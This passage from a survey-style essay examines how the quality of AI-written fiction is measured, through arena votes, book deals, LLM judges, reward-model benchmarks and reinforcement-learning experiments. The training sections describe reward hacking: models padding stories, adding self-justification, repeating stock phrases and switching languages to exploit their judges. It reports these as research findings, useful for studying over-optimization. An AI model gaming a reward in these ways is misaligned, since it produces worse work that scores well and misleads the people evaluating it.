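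LM Arena has little control over who votes or how carefully they read, and voters can choose without finishing both stories. They also seem to have different preferences from professionals. The reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on expert edits did barely better than chance on the LM Arena judgements in their benchmark. Those judgements may be noisy, or the public may care about different qualities from the ones editors correct.

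### Books for sale

Book buyers pay for what they choose, but their choices are even harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues cite economic research finding that language models have led to many more self-published books, many of which have few ratings on Amazon. Readers may have tried these books and disliked them, or may never have come across them.

Publishers' decisions can also depend on who wrote a book. In March 2026, Hachette canceled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain after people on social media claimed that AI had written most of it. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had generated about 78% of the text. Ballard denied using AI to write the book and said that an editor had made AI-assisted changes to an earlier, self-published version, according to *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a summary of *WIRED*'s reporting on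 the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The novelist Lionel Shriver points out that *Shy Girl* had a respectable 3.5 stars on the review site Goodreads, and asks whether it matters who wrote a book if readers enjoy it. The rating can't answer that question because it may mix scores from people who read the book before the accusations with scores from people who rated it because of them, and those two groups were judging different things.

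In a second case, Jerry Falade's first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, went to a fourteen-way auction, and the publisher Minotaur reportedly offered between $2 million and $2.5 million for two books. Then people who had read the manuscript began to say that it looked like AI. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Falade's agents withdrew it within days because they could no longer establish how he had written it. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor had accused Falade, a doctoral student, of using AI for parts of the book, which he denies.

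Spangher and colleagues treat book deals as one sign that people value a text. In such data, Falade's novel would have counted as a great success one week and a rejection soon afterwards, even though the manuscript had not changed.

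## Tests of automatic judges and reward models against people

Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use LLM judges or reward models instead. These are useful only if they pick the stories that people would pick. Researchers test this by giving them texts that people have already compared and counting how often they make the same choice. On LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories, the best LLM judge in Fein and colleagues' study agreed with people 73% of the time, and their trained reward models agreed up to 78% of the time. Other tests have found agreement rates from below chance to above 80%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the texts and decided which one was better.

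### Pairs without obvious mistakes

WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness*, tests whether automatic judges recognize the better of two responses when neither has glaring faults. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. Automatic screening removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request, and trained evaluators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. The differences in quality are large. In English, the preferred responses average 2.91 and the others 1.60.

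Conventional reward models, which output only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper contrasts these results with 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that figure is one model's score on the English pairs. The three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages, and the weakest scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese.

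The LLM judges also differed widely, so the paper's conclusion that they barely beat chance is true of their average but not of the best ones. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guesses will nearly always score between 47% and 53%. Nine of the 14 LLM judges scored above that range in English, led by Doubao-1.5-Pro with 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, too low to be chance, so it must have tended to favor the texts that the evaluators had marked down.

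The results for conventional reward models probably contain an error. Two of the four models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English average, standard deviation and scores in seven of eight genres. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0% and 49.0%. Two models with different training are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point in seven genres, so someone probably copied one row over the other. Leaving out both rows raises the group's average only from 52.7% to 54.7%. The error matters more for the paper's claim that larger reward models are no better than small ones, because Skywork-Gemma is the large model in that comparison. AceMath is also an odd choice for judging creative writing, since its developers built it to grade mathematics.

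*Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, but by its own statistics the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the gap. A judge that picks the longer text may get many pairs right. In LitBench, doing so would have been right 65% of the time before the researchers balanced the lengths. The results for WritingPreferenceBench include no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 81.8% comes from judging quality rather than length.

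The benchmark covers fiction as well as other writing, such as résumés, slogans and product reviews. On English fiction, the LLM judges averaged 53% accuracy, with scores from 41% to 71%. The paper also emphasizes that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, and a model would get those scores by judging two or nine of 11 pairs correctly. The low scores on English scripts are harder to dismiss because 13 of the 14 LLM judges fell below 50%, though the percentages suggest that this genre had only 23 pairs.

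Evaluators scored texts partly on taste, but their guide also told them to consider grammar, whether a text met every condition in the request, and whether it followed a rigid template, such as a subheading for every paragraph. They trained for eight hours to use the guide, and only four of them judged the English texts, so the labels reflect a small group's trained judgement. Because the labels partly measure ordinary competence, which should be easier to recognize than originality, the automatic judges' poor results are more surprising.

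### More judges and the order of the texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* gave 526 of these pairs to seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half right. If *f* is the share of pairs on which a judge contradicts itself in this way and *s* is its accuracy on the others, its overall accuracy is

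$$A=\frac{f}{2}+(1-f)\,s$$

The paper reports *A* and *f*, and solving for *s* gives the last column:

| Judge | Accuracy | Contradictory verdicts | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
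| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for opposite reasons. Kimi nearly always picks the same text when the order of a pair is reversed, but its choices match the evaluators' only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek's choice depends on the order in most pairs, but in the rest it agrees with the evaluators more often than any other judge. A developer could show DeepSeek each pair in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, though this would remove 62% of the pairs. The same filter would not help with Kimi, because it would remove very few of Kimi's verdicts.

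Written criteria made little difference. GPT-5.2 improved from 52.7% to 57.2% when the researchers gave it a list of criteria, but the other seven set-ups stayed the same or got slightly worse, so a lack of criteria was apparently not their problem.

None of these judges comes from a developer with a model in the top 15 of Arena's creative-writing ranking in November 2026. The models that currently write best may also be better judges, but the table gives little reason to assume so, since GPT-5.2, one of the more capable models in it, did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

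### One preferred story among four

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested judges on stories only. Each of the 1,133 items in their benchmark, StoryRMB, has a premise and four stories, one of them marked as the best. Guessing at random would find the best story 25% of the time. GPT-4o found it 66.3% of the time, Grok 3 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.8%. They also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, whose better version reached 75.0%.

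Some existing reward models did worse than guessing. QRM-Llama3.1-8B picked the best story 14.9% of the time, and two InternLM2 models picked it 18.7% and 21.3% of the time. With over a thousand items, scores this low mean the models favored something the labels penalize. The reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on professional writers' edits scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing.

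Accuracy among four stories is hard to compare with accuracy on pairs. The Bradley–Terry model allows a rough conversion if the three other stories are equally good and the best one scores *s* points higher. The chance of picking the best story is then

$$P_4=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+3}\qquad\text{among four, and}\qquad P_2=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1}\qquad\text{in a pair}$$

On this basis, GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to about 86% on pairs, and StoryReward's 75.0% corresponds to about 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's StoryRMB score corresponds to about 80% on pairs, but it scored 66% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench. So StoryRMB seems to be the easier test for an LLM judge, even though Xia and colleagues present GPT-4o's 66.3% as evidence that existing judges perform poorly.

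One likely reason is that language models produced the first version of the labels. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored the machine-written stories for each premise. When their rankings differed strongly (an average rank correlation below 0.6), people ranked the stories themselves. Otherwise, people verified a ranking decided by the models' majority vote. Someone who checks a plausible ranking will often accept it, even if they would have ranked the stories differently themselves. The labels therefore probably retain some of the models' preferences, and another LLM with similar preferences will appear to agree with people.

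In *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, the scores of five LLM judges all correlated with each other above 0.5, but those from GLM-4 and GPT-4o correlated very poorly with people's scores. Human experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.67. Similar scores from several language models are therefore weak evidence that people would judge a story the same way.

StoryReward's training data depends on similar shortcuts. Xia and colleagues collected about 100,000 pairs:

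| Approximate number of pairs | Preferred story | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | A human story with more readers | A similar human story with fewer readers |
| 30,000 | A human story | An LLM's rewrite, with a flaw such as a worse ending |
| 10,000 | An LLM's continuation, written with access to the author's own | An LLM's continuation, written without it |
| The rest, over half | The LLM story that another LLM picked | The LLM story it rejected |

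The two middle rows assume that a human story beats its rewrite and that seeing the author's continuation helps. The researchers checked each assumption on 20 samples. Even if all 20 had supported an assumption, it could still be wrong in up to 14% of cases (at 95% confidence), or about 4,000 of the 30,000 rewritten pairs. That much noise wouldn't ruin a reward model, but there is a greater risk that the model learns to recognize human writing instead of good writing.

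StoryRMB can't rule out the possibility that a reward model simply favors human-written stories. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse on items where a person had written the preferred story, while StoryReward did better. They take this as a sign that StoryReward is closer to human preferences. But the human story is always the right answer on these items, so a model that always chose it, however bad the story, would score 100% on them.

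A separate experiment gives better evidence for StoryReward. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and two people independently ranked them, with a third settling disagreements. Each reward model then picked one story per premise. StoryReward's pick ranked below the other reward model's pick in fewer than 30% of comparisons. This evidence is better because people ranked the stories directly, and because one model wrote all of them, so a reward model could not do well just by recognizing human writing.

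### Judges that give nearly everything full marks

Many evaluations use an LLM judge to score one story at a time. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared such scores with readers' ratings of 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 machine stories. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 of the machine stories. The 115 recruited readers rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities, also without information about the source.

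People rated the human and machine stories similarly. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only clear differences were that people found the machine stories more detailed and more authentic. The LLM judge gave every machine story 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, value and two other qualities. It also gave most of the human stories 5 for creativity, and their average was 4.90.

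Scores like these can't show which machine story is best. Among the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest. The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from people's. Stories that people found creative were usually ones they also found novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, so a judge of this kind will reward a model for adding detail.

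Some features of the study probably made the mismatch look worse than it is. People were told that 5 meant "excellent", whereas the judge's instructions defined it as clear and strong evidence of the quality being rated, which many competent stories would meet. Each story also received only about 2.2 ratings from people, and averages of so few ratings are so noisy that even a perfect judge would correlate only moderately with them. Most raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories. Some raters may therefore have compared machine-written stories with machine-translated ones, which could have hidden a real difference between human and machine writing.

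The judge's preference for machine stories may also depend on the model and the texts. Haverals and Martin tested 13 language models on Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and found that author labels strongly swayed their choices. Separating the effects of label and text, as was done for human readers, suggests that without labels the models would have had almost no preference, choosing GPT-4's passages about 47% of the time. The difference from the judge's result may simply be because Queneau writes better than an average Reddit user.

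Judges can also be too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), an LLM judge rated story plots for logic and originality, and the researchers counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 on both. By that measure, only 3 of the 150 creative plots and none of the 150 others counted as creative. Tutone and colleagues' judge had the opposite problem, giving almost everything top marks. An LLM's score therefore means little until someone has compared it with people's scores on similar texts. The same applies to leaderboards that use LLM judges, such as EQ-Bench's Creative Writing v3.

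### Texts that hardly anyone would prefer

Most of these tests are limited by uncertainty about what people prefer. Researchers can avoid this by giving a judge text so bad that the right answer is clear.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, paired short stories with copies that had the same words in random order. Their judges were successive training stages of two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each starting with a base model that had only been pre-trained. The researchers asked each judge about 60 such pairs and measured the probability that its next word would be "A" or "B", so that even a base model could answer.

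When asked which text was better, every judge preferred the intact story to the scrambled words in at least 88% of pairs. When asked which was more creative, the base models still chose the story in 95% and 88% of pairs, but the models from every later training stage failed. Most of the models that failed tended to answer "A" regardless of the text, but Zephyr's model after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this model took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

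The researchers also found a grammatical mistake in one of their questions, which had the judges complete the phrase "The more better response is Response". Correcting it made little difference when they retested two of the judges, so the mistake doesn't explain why "better" worked and "creative" didn't.

These are small models, and a current LLM judge would presumably detect scrambled words, but it may still rate nonsense highly if it sounds literary. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, took three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, and produced increasingly far-fetched versions using film-noir atmosphere, references to the body and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026)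 reports that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One of the most extreme versions scored highly with the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Heilig found the weakness across several releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognize them. If so, anyone who repeats the test needs new sentences, because a model can learn to recognize well-known examples without getting better at judging writing.

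Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved in Heilig's work, doubts that people are very different from automatic judges. General readers did rate machine-written five-sentence stories as more creative than human ones, possibly because of their elaborate language. But those stories made sense, and readers who enjoy ornate prose may still object when it means nothing. A fair comparison would need people to rate Heilig's sentences too.

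### Whether trained judges favor predictable stories

A model trained to write like a chatbot may also learn to like chatbot prose when it judges. Its verdicts would then show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that a language model finds likely. Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly set out to test this. They measured how surprising each story was to a language model:

$$\text{surprise}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(\text{token}_i\mid\text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

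*n* is the number of tokens in the story, and a lower value means a more predictable story. Training made stories from both the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0–9.2% less surprising than those by OLMo-2's base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24–25%.

To see whether the models' taste had also changed, the researchers had each judge compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. They then estimated how the probability of picking a story depended on its surprise relative to the other story, holding the difference in length fixed. For OLMo-2's base model, this probability fell by 0.057 for each additional unit of surprise. After all the training, it fell by 0.069. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 units, so the more predictable story's advantage grew from about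 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's judges slightly favored the less predictable story, and more so after training.

The models' writing changed much more clearly than their preferences between stories. But the experiment used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out a moderate change in preference. The true shift towards predictable stories could be as large as 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages. The more predictable one usually came from the later stage, so a judge might prefer it for some other improvement.

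Other biases did grow with training. Swapping the order of the two stories changed the OLMo-2 judges' answers about creativity by an average of 15 percentage points at first and 37 later. Judges in both model families also came to favor longer stories when judging creativity, though OLMo-2's judges increasingly favored shorter ones when asked which story was better. None of the judges could reliably tell when a story had been written for a different prompt.

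Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to build a cleaner test, using pairs of equally good stories that came from the same model and differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, made the writing less predictable but also damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing how each story had been made, and preferred the more predictable story in six.

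Readers in Tutone and colleagues' study also rated more predictable stories slightly higher, most clearly for how well a story achieved its aim. An automatic judge that does the same may be responding to coherence, as people do. To show that the judge is biased toward predictability, researchers would need to test it on stories that are unpredictable but good, which a stronger model or skilled human writers could write.

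### When written reasoning helps

*Beyond Correctness* attributes the success of its best reward model to the reasoning the model writes before its verdict. On LitBench, by contrast, generative reward models reached 78% without reasoning and only 72% with it. The two benchmarks differ in their labels, texts and the models they compare, and all three differences could contribute to the conflicting results.

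Evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench had to learn and apply a detailed guide, so a judge that works through similar criteria imitates what they did. Reddit users, by contrast, can upvote a story without having a reason. Spangher and colleagues' results also suggest that criteria stated in words miss more of what drives Reddit votes than of what drives experts' choices. If written reasoning makes a model base its verdict on what it can put into words, it should reduce accuracy more when the model predicts upvotes than when it predicts experts' scores.

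The differences between the texts support the same conclusion. A request for a product review or a résumé comes with many conditions, and a judge that checks them one by one may notice things it would miss in a quick reading. The LitBench texts are all stories, and the winner often has a better joke or twist, which a judge won't necessarily appreciate more after listing its merits.

The comparison of models in *Beyond Correctness* provides little evidence that reasoning improved accuracy. Its best and worst generative reward models both write out their reasoning and have 7 billion parameters, yet their accuracy differs by 25 percentage points in English. RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason, scored 62.6%, about the same as a reasoning model twice its size. Among the LLM judges, reasoning ability and accuracy were unrelated. The closest thing to a controlled test on these texts is in LongJudgeBench,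 where switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Fein and colleagues trained the models with and without reasoning on the same story pairs, so their comparison is fairer. The evidence that reasoning hurts on Reddit votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps on experts' scores. The 81.8% is mainly evidence that one model did well, for reasons nobody has isolated.

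Reasoning may also fail because of how developers train it. They usually reward a generative reward model for picking the right text. With only two options, the model will often pick correctly through bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to prevent this by using human-written critiques. Their training set has 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 come with a human critique and the rest only with a preferred answer.

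From the critiques, a second model learns to list the points that a good assessment of a pair should cover. A third checks how many of these points the reward model's reasoning gets right (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*). The quality of the reasoning is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

If the reasoning gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong, *q* is 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of *q* for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. The two helper models are needed only during training.

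The method made the reasoning more reliable. In a test on general questions, where GPT-5.5 compared the reasoning to human critiques, 17% of the correct verdicts had unreliable reasoning, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues trained the model without the reward for *q*. Accuracy on creative writing improved less. On LitBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 65.7% with the full method and 63.3% when rewarded only for correct verdicts. Gemma 3 12B, a larger model, reached 69.6% and 66.7%.

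However, direct preference optimization on the same pairs brought the larger model to 69.3% without any critiques, so the critiques added almost nothing to its score on LitBench. They helped more in predicting public votes from LM Arena, where the larger model scored 65.2% with the full method and 61.8% with direct preference optimization. The critiques came from a dataset of answers by general-purpose assistants, and critiques of stories might help more in judging fiction.

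## Experiments that train models on judgements of story quality

A judge that agrees with readers about existing stories may still be a poor guide for training, because the model being trained can start to write stories unlike any the judge was tested on.

### One step of training

Ye and Benton and the team behind *Rewarding Creativity* both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. The model writes several stories for the same prompt, and a judge scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each story's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

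$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of story *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. In an invented example, a judge scores four stories out of 100, and the scores have an average of 66 and a standard deviation of 6.32.

| Story | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | −4 | −0.63 |
| B | 70 | +4 | +0.63 |
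| C | 74 | +8 | +1.26 |
| D | 58 | −8 | −1.26 |

Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make every token of B and C slightly more likely in its context and every token of A and D slightly less likely, with twice as strong a push for C as for B. A cap on the size of each change keeps a single group of stories from altering the model much. The cycle then repeats with other prompts. Ye and Benton's version uses eight stories for each of eight prompts, so every step needs 64 scores.

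The advantages depend only on differences between scores within a group. If the judge had added 20 points to every score, the advantages would be the same, so a harsh judge can be as useful as a generous one. But if a judge gives every story full marks, as Llama 3.3 70B nearly did in Tutone and colleagues' study, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 65.5, 66.5, 67 and 65 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table, even if the half-point differences were noise. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times in Ye and Benton's experiments, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Noise of that size would explain about half of the variance in the table. Averaging over thousands of groups cancels out this noise but not a judge's consistent mistakes.

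### A strong judge and a weak one

Ye and Benton studied how to train a model when an expert can grade only a small fraction of its stories. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts that each suggested a topic in one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. It critiqued each 1,000-word story and then scored it from 0 to 100.

Some of the expert's taste came from its instructions. Ye and Benton told Claude to insist on logical coherence and sound technique, and to dislike clichés, explicit philosophical musings and overwrought prose. They also told it not to favour any theme, since almost any idea can work if the writer handles it well.

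Ye and Benton first had Claude grade every story during training, to see how much the model could improve. The model's average score rose by 39 points. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a model's stories become much alike, and they chose by hand when to stop. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how much sameness they accepted. Claude graded one story at a time, so it couldn't penalize a story for resembling earlier ones. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, though such a penalty might have slowed the collapse.

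Claude supplied both the training scores and the final scores. The 39 points show that Qwen learned to write stories Claude rates highly, but testing whether it did so partly by exploiting Claude's mistakes would require a different judge, preferably a human.

Next, they replaced Claude with a weak judge, Qwen3-8B itself, using the same grading instructions. Claude's scores, which they now used only for checking, rose at first and then fell. Over-optimization began within a few hundred steps. Even at its best checkpoint, the model had gained only about 3 of the 39 points (8%). The turning point varied a lot between runs, so a developer can't rely on stopping after a fixed number of steps.

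This happened even though the two judges' scores were positively correlated. Suppose Claude gives the four stories the scores in the table, and Qwen gives A, B, C and D scores of 80, 78, 86 and 76. Qwen puts A and B in the wrong order, but the correlation is still 0.76, so a small step towards Qwen's favorites should also raise Claude's scores. Ye and Benton express this as an approximation:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{weak}}\big]$$

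The left side is the expected change in the expert's average score, η is the step size, and the expectation is the average product of the expert's score and the weak judge's advantage. A positive correlation within groups makes this average positive.

The approximation was too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even when Claude's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that stories get worse more abruptly than they get better, because a story that becomes incoherent or far too long loses many points at once. The correlation also shrinks as training changes the stories. Agreement rates on fixed sets of stories, such as those for LitBench or StoryRMB, can therefore help researchers choose between judges but don't show how long a judge will stay reliable during training.

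### What over-optimized stories look like

In one of Ye and Benton's runs, Claude's scores dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and started switching languages. Other researchers have described subtler faults.

Jia and colleagues found that reward models often favor long responses and responses that end with self-justification, meaning text that explains or praises the response. They trained one model with a conventional reward model and another with a generative one. Self-justification made up 22% of the average response from the first model and 4% from the second. The first model's responses were also 45% longer. The researchers also used different training algorithms for the two models, so the type of reward model may not fully account for these differences.

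In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model trained to write very long texts often opened with stock phrases such as "Early morning" because these reliably earned good scores. When the researchers penalized repetition, the model sometimes repeated passages with a few words changed, which still helped it reach the required length. The reward model also gave slightly higher scores to certain sophisticated-sounding words.

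*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a list of written penalties that grows during training. One penalizes dialogue that only sounds profound, such as answering "I want to die" with "You are dead." Others penalize stories of over 2,000 words that repeat the same confrontation with new villains or continue past their natural ending through several epilogues. According to one description, lower-scoring stories in the same group were more focused, so the reward model must have rewarded the padding.

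Most of these features are not faults in themselves. In stories by people, a longer text may reflect more effort and an unusual word may be well chosen, so a reward model can predict preferences fairly well by treating such features as signs of quality. A model trained with that reward model can then score higher by writing longer stories with more unusual words, even if the stories are no better.

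### Fresh feedback for the judge

When over-optimization begins, Ye and Benton stop training on the weak judge, collect new written critiques from the expert, update the judge and then resume training. They check the expert's scores often because they found over-optimization hard to undo.

The first version updates only the judge's instructions. Claude sees ten stories that both judges have graded and writes a rubric, a detailed list of criteria with points for each, aimed at what the weak judge misses. Claude writes 20 rubrics this way, and Ye and Benton keep the three whose scores agree best with Claude's on 800 other stories. Training then continues for 50 steps at a time, and after each block Claude grades 100 stories to check for over-optimization.

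Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the 39 points, or about 14, using around 3,000 expert-graded stories, about 50 times fewer than when Claude graded everything. But the model improved little after the first update, and later rubrics stopped working sooner. Giving the judge five graded examples instead of a rubric was largely ineffective, except when the examples were chosen separately for each prompt. That also recovered about 35%, using around 5,000 graded stories.

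In the second version, they fine-tune the judge to reproduce Claude's full written assessment, including the critique and the score. This needs a large first batch, because fine-tuning on a small one made the judge agree less with Claude than before. The numbers of graded stories in the following table are approximate, and some come from combining the reported batch sizes and ratios.

| Judge used in training | Stories graded by Claude | Share of the 39 points recovered |
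|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, never updated | Checks only | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B with updated rubrics | 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on small batches | 7,500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on large batches | 50,000 | 100% |

The critiques were essential. Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict Claude's scores but not its critiques, using as many graded stories as in the last row of the table. After every update, the model over-optimized against this judge within 200 steps. A judge trained on the critiques alone still recovered about 80%. So human editors who dislike giving scores could perhaps write only comments.

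This result seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that written reasoning made reward models less accurate on LitBench. But LitBench's stories are fixed, whereas Ye and Benton's judges had to remain reliable while a model was being trained to score highly with them. A judge that has learned to name faults may detect them in kinds of stories that weren't in its training data.

A further experiment by Ye and Benton shows why new feedback is needed as the model changes. They took the judges from successive rounds of fine-tuning and used each to train a new copy of the original model. All the judges agreed about equally well with Claude on the original model's stories. Training with the second- or third-round judge recovered the full gain, but training with the first-round judge, which had seen only the original model's stories, did not. The later judges had learned from a partly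 trained model's stories, and these probably contained faults that the original model's stories lacked.

Fine-tuned judges also recovered the full gain in the study's other test case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Rubrics did no better there than an unchanged judge. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

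These percentages measure how well the methods recover a language model's taste. No person graded the stories. Human experts would probably be less consistent than Claude and disagree with one another, which could raise the number of critiques needed.

Writing the critiques would still take a lot of work, but perhaps a manageable amount. The writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* took around three hours to edit 25 paragraphs of 200 words, or 36 minutes per 1,000 words. If critiquing a 1,000-word story took as long, 150,000 stories would take 90,000 hours. The 7,500 stories for small-batch fine-tuning would take 4,500 hours, or about eleven weeks for ten full-time editors.

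### Training on screenwriters' choices

For *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, professional screenwriters chose the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair, then do so again with the order of the stories swapped. They kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third, passed this test, compared with the quarter that would be expected if the verdicts were random.

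The researchers fine-tuned a generative reward model on these 1,400 analyses. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining human-labelled pairs and on pairs where several language models had agreed whichever order the pair was shown in. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers increased the weight of confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers by half, and halved the weight of confident correct answers, to focus training on what the model had not yet learned.

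It is not entirely clear how much the preference data reflects screenwriters' judgements. An appendix describes the data as annotations by language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but the paper doesn't state how many pairs these models labelled.

The largest version of the reward model chose the same story as screenwriters 68.3% of the time on 500 further pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the screenwriters 62.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a conventional reward model 54.1%. With only 500 pairs, 54.1% is not clearly better than guessing.

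GRPO needs a score for each story, but the reward model only compares two stories at a time. The researchers pick one story in each group at random as the reference. Any story that beats it earns 1, any story that loses to it earns −1, and the reference gets 0. If B is the reference in the earlier group of four, C earns 1 while A and D earn −1. This method takes three comparisons for four stories, instead of the six needed to compare every pair, but it ignores some differences in quality. If C is the reference, for example, A, B and D all earn −1, so the model doesn't learn that B was better than D.

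The model that wrote the stories was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers had already trained it on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. For each excerpt, it received the background, character profiles and an outline of the plot. After reinforcement learning, people compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

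| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that training on these judgements worked, because the two models differ only in the reinforcement learning. Leaving out ties, people preferred the trained model's stories about 80% of the time. The win over Gemini is harder to interpret, since the extra fiction and the novel excerpts could also have contributed.

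The paper attributes much of the improvement to the reward model's written reasoning. When the researchers changed only the type of reward model, people preferred the stories from the reasoning version 62.7% of the time. But the conventional version did no better than guessing on the screenwriters' test, so the comparison shows only that an informative reward model works better than a nearly uninformative one.

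The paper doesn't state who the human readers were, how many took part or whether they knew which model had written each story. The researchers also collected ratings for coherence, creativity and engagement but did not report them, so it is unclear which of these improved. Every prompt included an outline, so the evaluation mostly tested how well the models write up a given plot rather than invent their own.

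### Unlearning flattery

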